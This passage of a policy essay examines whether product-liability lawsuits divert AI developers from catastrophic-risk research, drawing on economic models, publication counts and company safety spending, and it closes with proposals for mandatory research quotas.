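Developers may fund catastrophic-risk research even if it saves them nothing in damages, because many people who work on AI safety want to prevent catastrophes. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly assume that people do some work without extra pay, which is why a teacher on a fixed salary still teaches creative thinking. Shareholders may be less willing to fund the research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. But Anthropic wrote the filing for prospective investors, so its tone is weak evidence of how much the company spends on safety.

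Finally, investors and regulators can penalise a developer for a near miss that would lead to little liability in court. Suppose the $1 million of catastrophic-risk research also reduced the expected cost of delayed releases and lost investment after near misses by $2.5 million. The research would then save $3.5 million in total, and the developer would prefer it to the product fixes. OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that such costs can be large. The punitive damages Weil proposes for near misses could also make the developer prefer the research if they raised the collectable share above 15%.

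### When developers and deployers share liability

How much liability improves product safety may also depend on which company has to pay. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer service chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. The developer first decides how much safety training to do and then negotiates an access fee with each agency. Each agency then decides how much training to add before competing for customers.

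In the basic version, the developer pays nothing for accidents, but it still has a reason to make the model safer because agencies will pay more for a model that causes them fewer losses. Its fees capture only part of this benefit, so it may invest less in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The agencies generally invest more than that because each wants an advantage over the others. If the developer does more training, the agencies cut their own by an equivalent amount, so total safety rises only once the developer has done more than the agencies would have chosen to do themselves.

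Tsoy then makes the developer liable as well. The incentive to invest now depends on

(b + b′) × (1 − a − a′ − w)

The first bracket contains the accident costs that more training could remove, with b for the agencies' existing costs and b′ for the developer's new liability. The second bracket determines how much the agencies sell. In it, 1 is the highest price any customer would pay, a is an agency's cost even with a perfectly trained model, a′ is the new liability that training could not remove, and w is the cost of running the model.

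New liability therefore makes training more valuable, but it also makes the chatbot more expensive, which reduces sales and the profit from improving the model. These two effects on the incentive to invest in training multiply. If the first raised the incentive by 50% and the second reduced it by 10%, the incentive would rise by 35% overall. If the first raised it by only 5%, the incentive would fall by about 5%. Liability leads to more investment when training can prevent most of the accidents the developer would have to pay for.

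If lawmakers merely move part of the agencies' existing liability to the developer, however, the developer raises its access fees to cover what it expects to pay, and safety investment and everyone's profits stay the same. For example, if $10 million of expected damages moved from the agencies to the developer, the agencies would pay $10 million more in fees.

This conclusion depends on the agencies being able to pay. If a small agency would go bankrupt before paying for an accident, making a rich developer liable gives the victims a new source of compensation. The developer's liability is then partly new, which can affect how much it spends on safety.

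Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers errors that become steadily rarer as a developer adds training data. In an extension with several safety problems, spending on one has no effect on spending on the others. The model therefore leaves out the competition between tasks that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe. It can help predict when liability will increase product safety, but not whether liability would reduce catastrophic-risk research.

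### Evidence from research and spending

If product lawsuits diverted developers from catastrophic-risk research, the developers' publications might show a change. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025, before most of the suits. It classified 255 of 1,272 papers from AI companies (20%) as work on safety and reliability, compared with 14% of academic papers. The companies concentrated on testing and alignment, which were both growing quickly. They published little about risks that appear after a model's release and hardly anything about the safety of agents.

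At that time, research on the harms that families would later sue over had not displaced alignment in companies' published work. But papers are a poor measure of product safety work, since a company can add a parental control without publishing anything about it. The period also ended five months before the Raines sued OpenAI, so the papers cannot show how developers responded to the lawsuit.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) covers 2,182 safety papers from across the research field between 2020 and 2025. Interpretability accounts for 35% of them, red-teaming (deliberate attacks to find a model's faults) for 19%, and training models to be aligned for 18%. The paper describes catastrophic risks as almost absent from this peer-reviewed work. That finding depends partly on classification, because a study on detecting deception inside a model might help prevent a catastrophe without mentioning one.

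The paper also finds that safety research has shifted from understanding models towards attacking and constraining them. Lawsuits do not obviously explain this shift, since the count includes academics who face no liability for chatbots. Almost 94% of the papers relied on automated measurements, so researchers may favour problems that are easy to measure even when liability gives them no reason to.

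Figures on spending are scarcer. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic gave no total for safety research and said the returns on its safety investments were unclear. The company said in a blog post that safety received 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development during one sample week in July 2026. Its computing and infrastructure costs for the first half of the year were $8.95 billion. If that week was typical, safety's share was at most about $540 million, which assumes that all of those costs were for research and development. The company published no comparable figure from before the lawsuits, and the 6% does not distinguish product safety from catastrophic-risk research.

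In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years. Several states now allege that it broke a pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. Even if they are right, product lawsuits may not have been the cause, because OpenAI also needed computing power for customers and new models. The states' suits show one way liability can affect research directly, because a company that misleads people about its research budget may have to pay penalties.

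Developers' visible responses fit the prediction that pressure leads them to fix whatever has just gone wrong. Lawsuits over deaths came before changes for teenagers and people in crisis, and the attack on Hugging Face came before tighter isolation and monitoring of agents. Anthropic also delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, so developers sometimes make large sacrifices to reduce risks for which they might never owe damages. These examples don't show whether alignment research grew or shrank as a result.

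The available evidence is not enough to tell whether liability diverts developers from catastrophic-risk research. That would require several years of figures on spending, staff and computing power for each kind of safety work, both from developers that faced lawsuits and from those that did not. The industry's growth would still complicate the comparison. With revenue 14 times as high as a year earlier, Anthropic could have tripled its spending on alignment while cutting alignment's share of the budget.

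### Requiring the research directly

Weakening product liability would be a poor way to protect catastrophic-risk research, because users would lose a real protection for an uncertain benefit. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that an employer can protect hard-to-measure work by assigning it and measurable work to different people, or by restricting activities that compete with it. A developer could likewise give catastrophic-risk research its own staff and computing budget, which managers could not reassign after a lawsuit.

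A government could also require a minimum amount of research. Gan cites two such proposals. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes setting aside a minimum share of computing power for transparent safety research, and Bengio and colleagues call for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In Gan's model, such research does more good if it happens early, because the knowledge reduces every later danger. A quota could apply from the start, whereas a developer may not take liability seriously until someone has been hurt.

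A quota would be difficult to enforce. Gan notes that cloud companies can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but that safety research is harder to distinguish from work on more capable models. Some research improves both safety and capability, so a developer could meet part of its quota with work it already wanted to do for commercial reasons.
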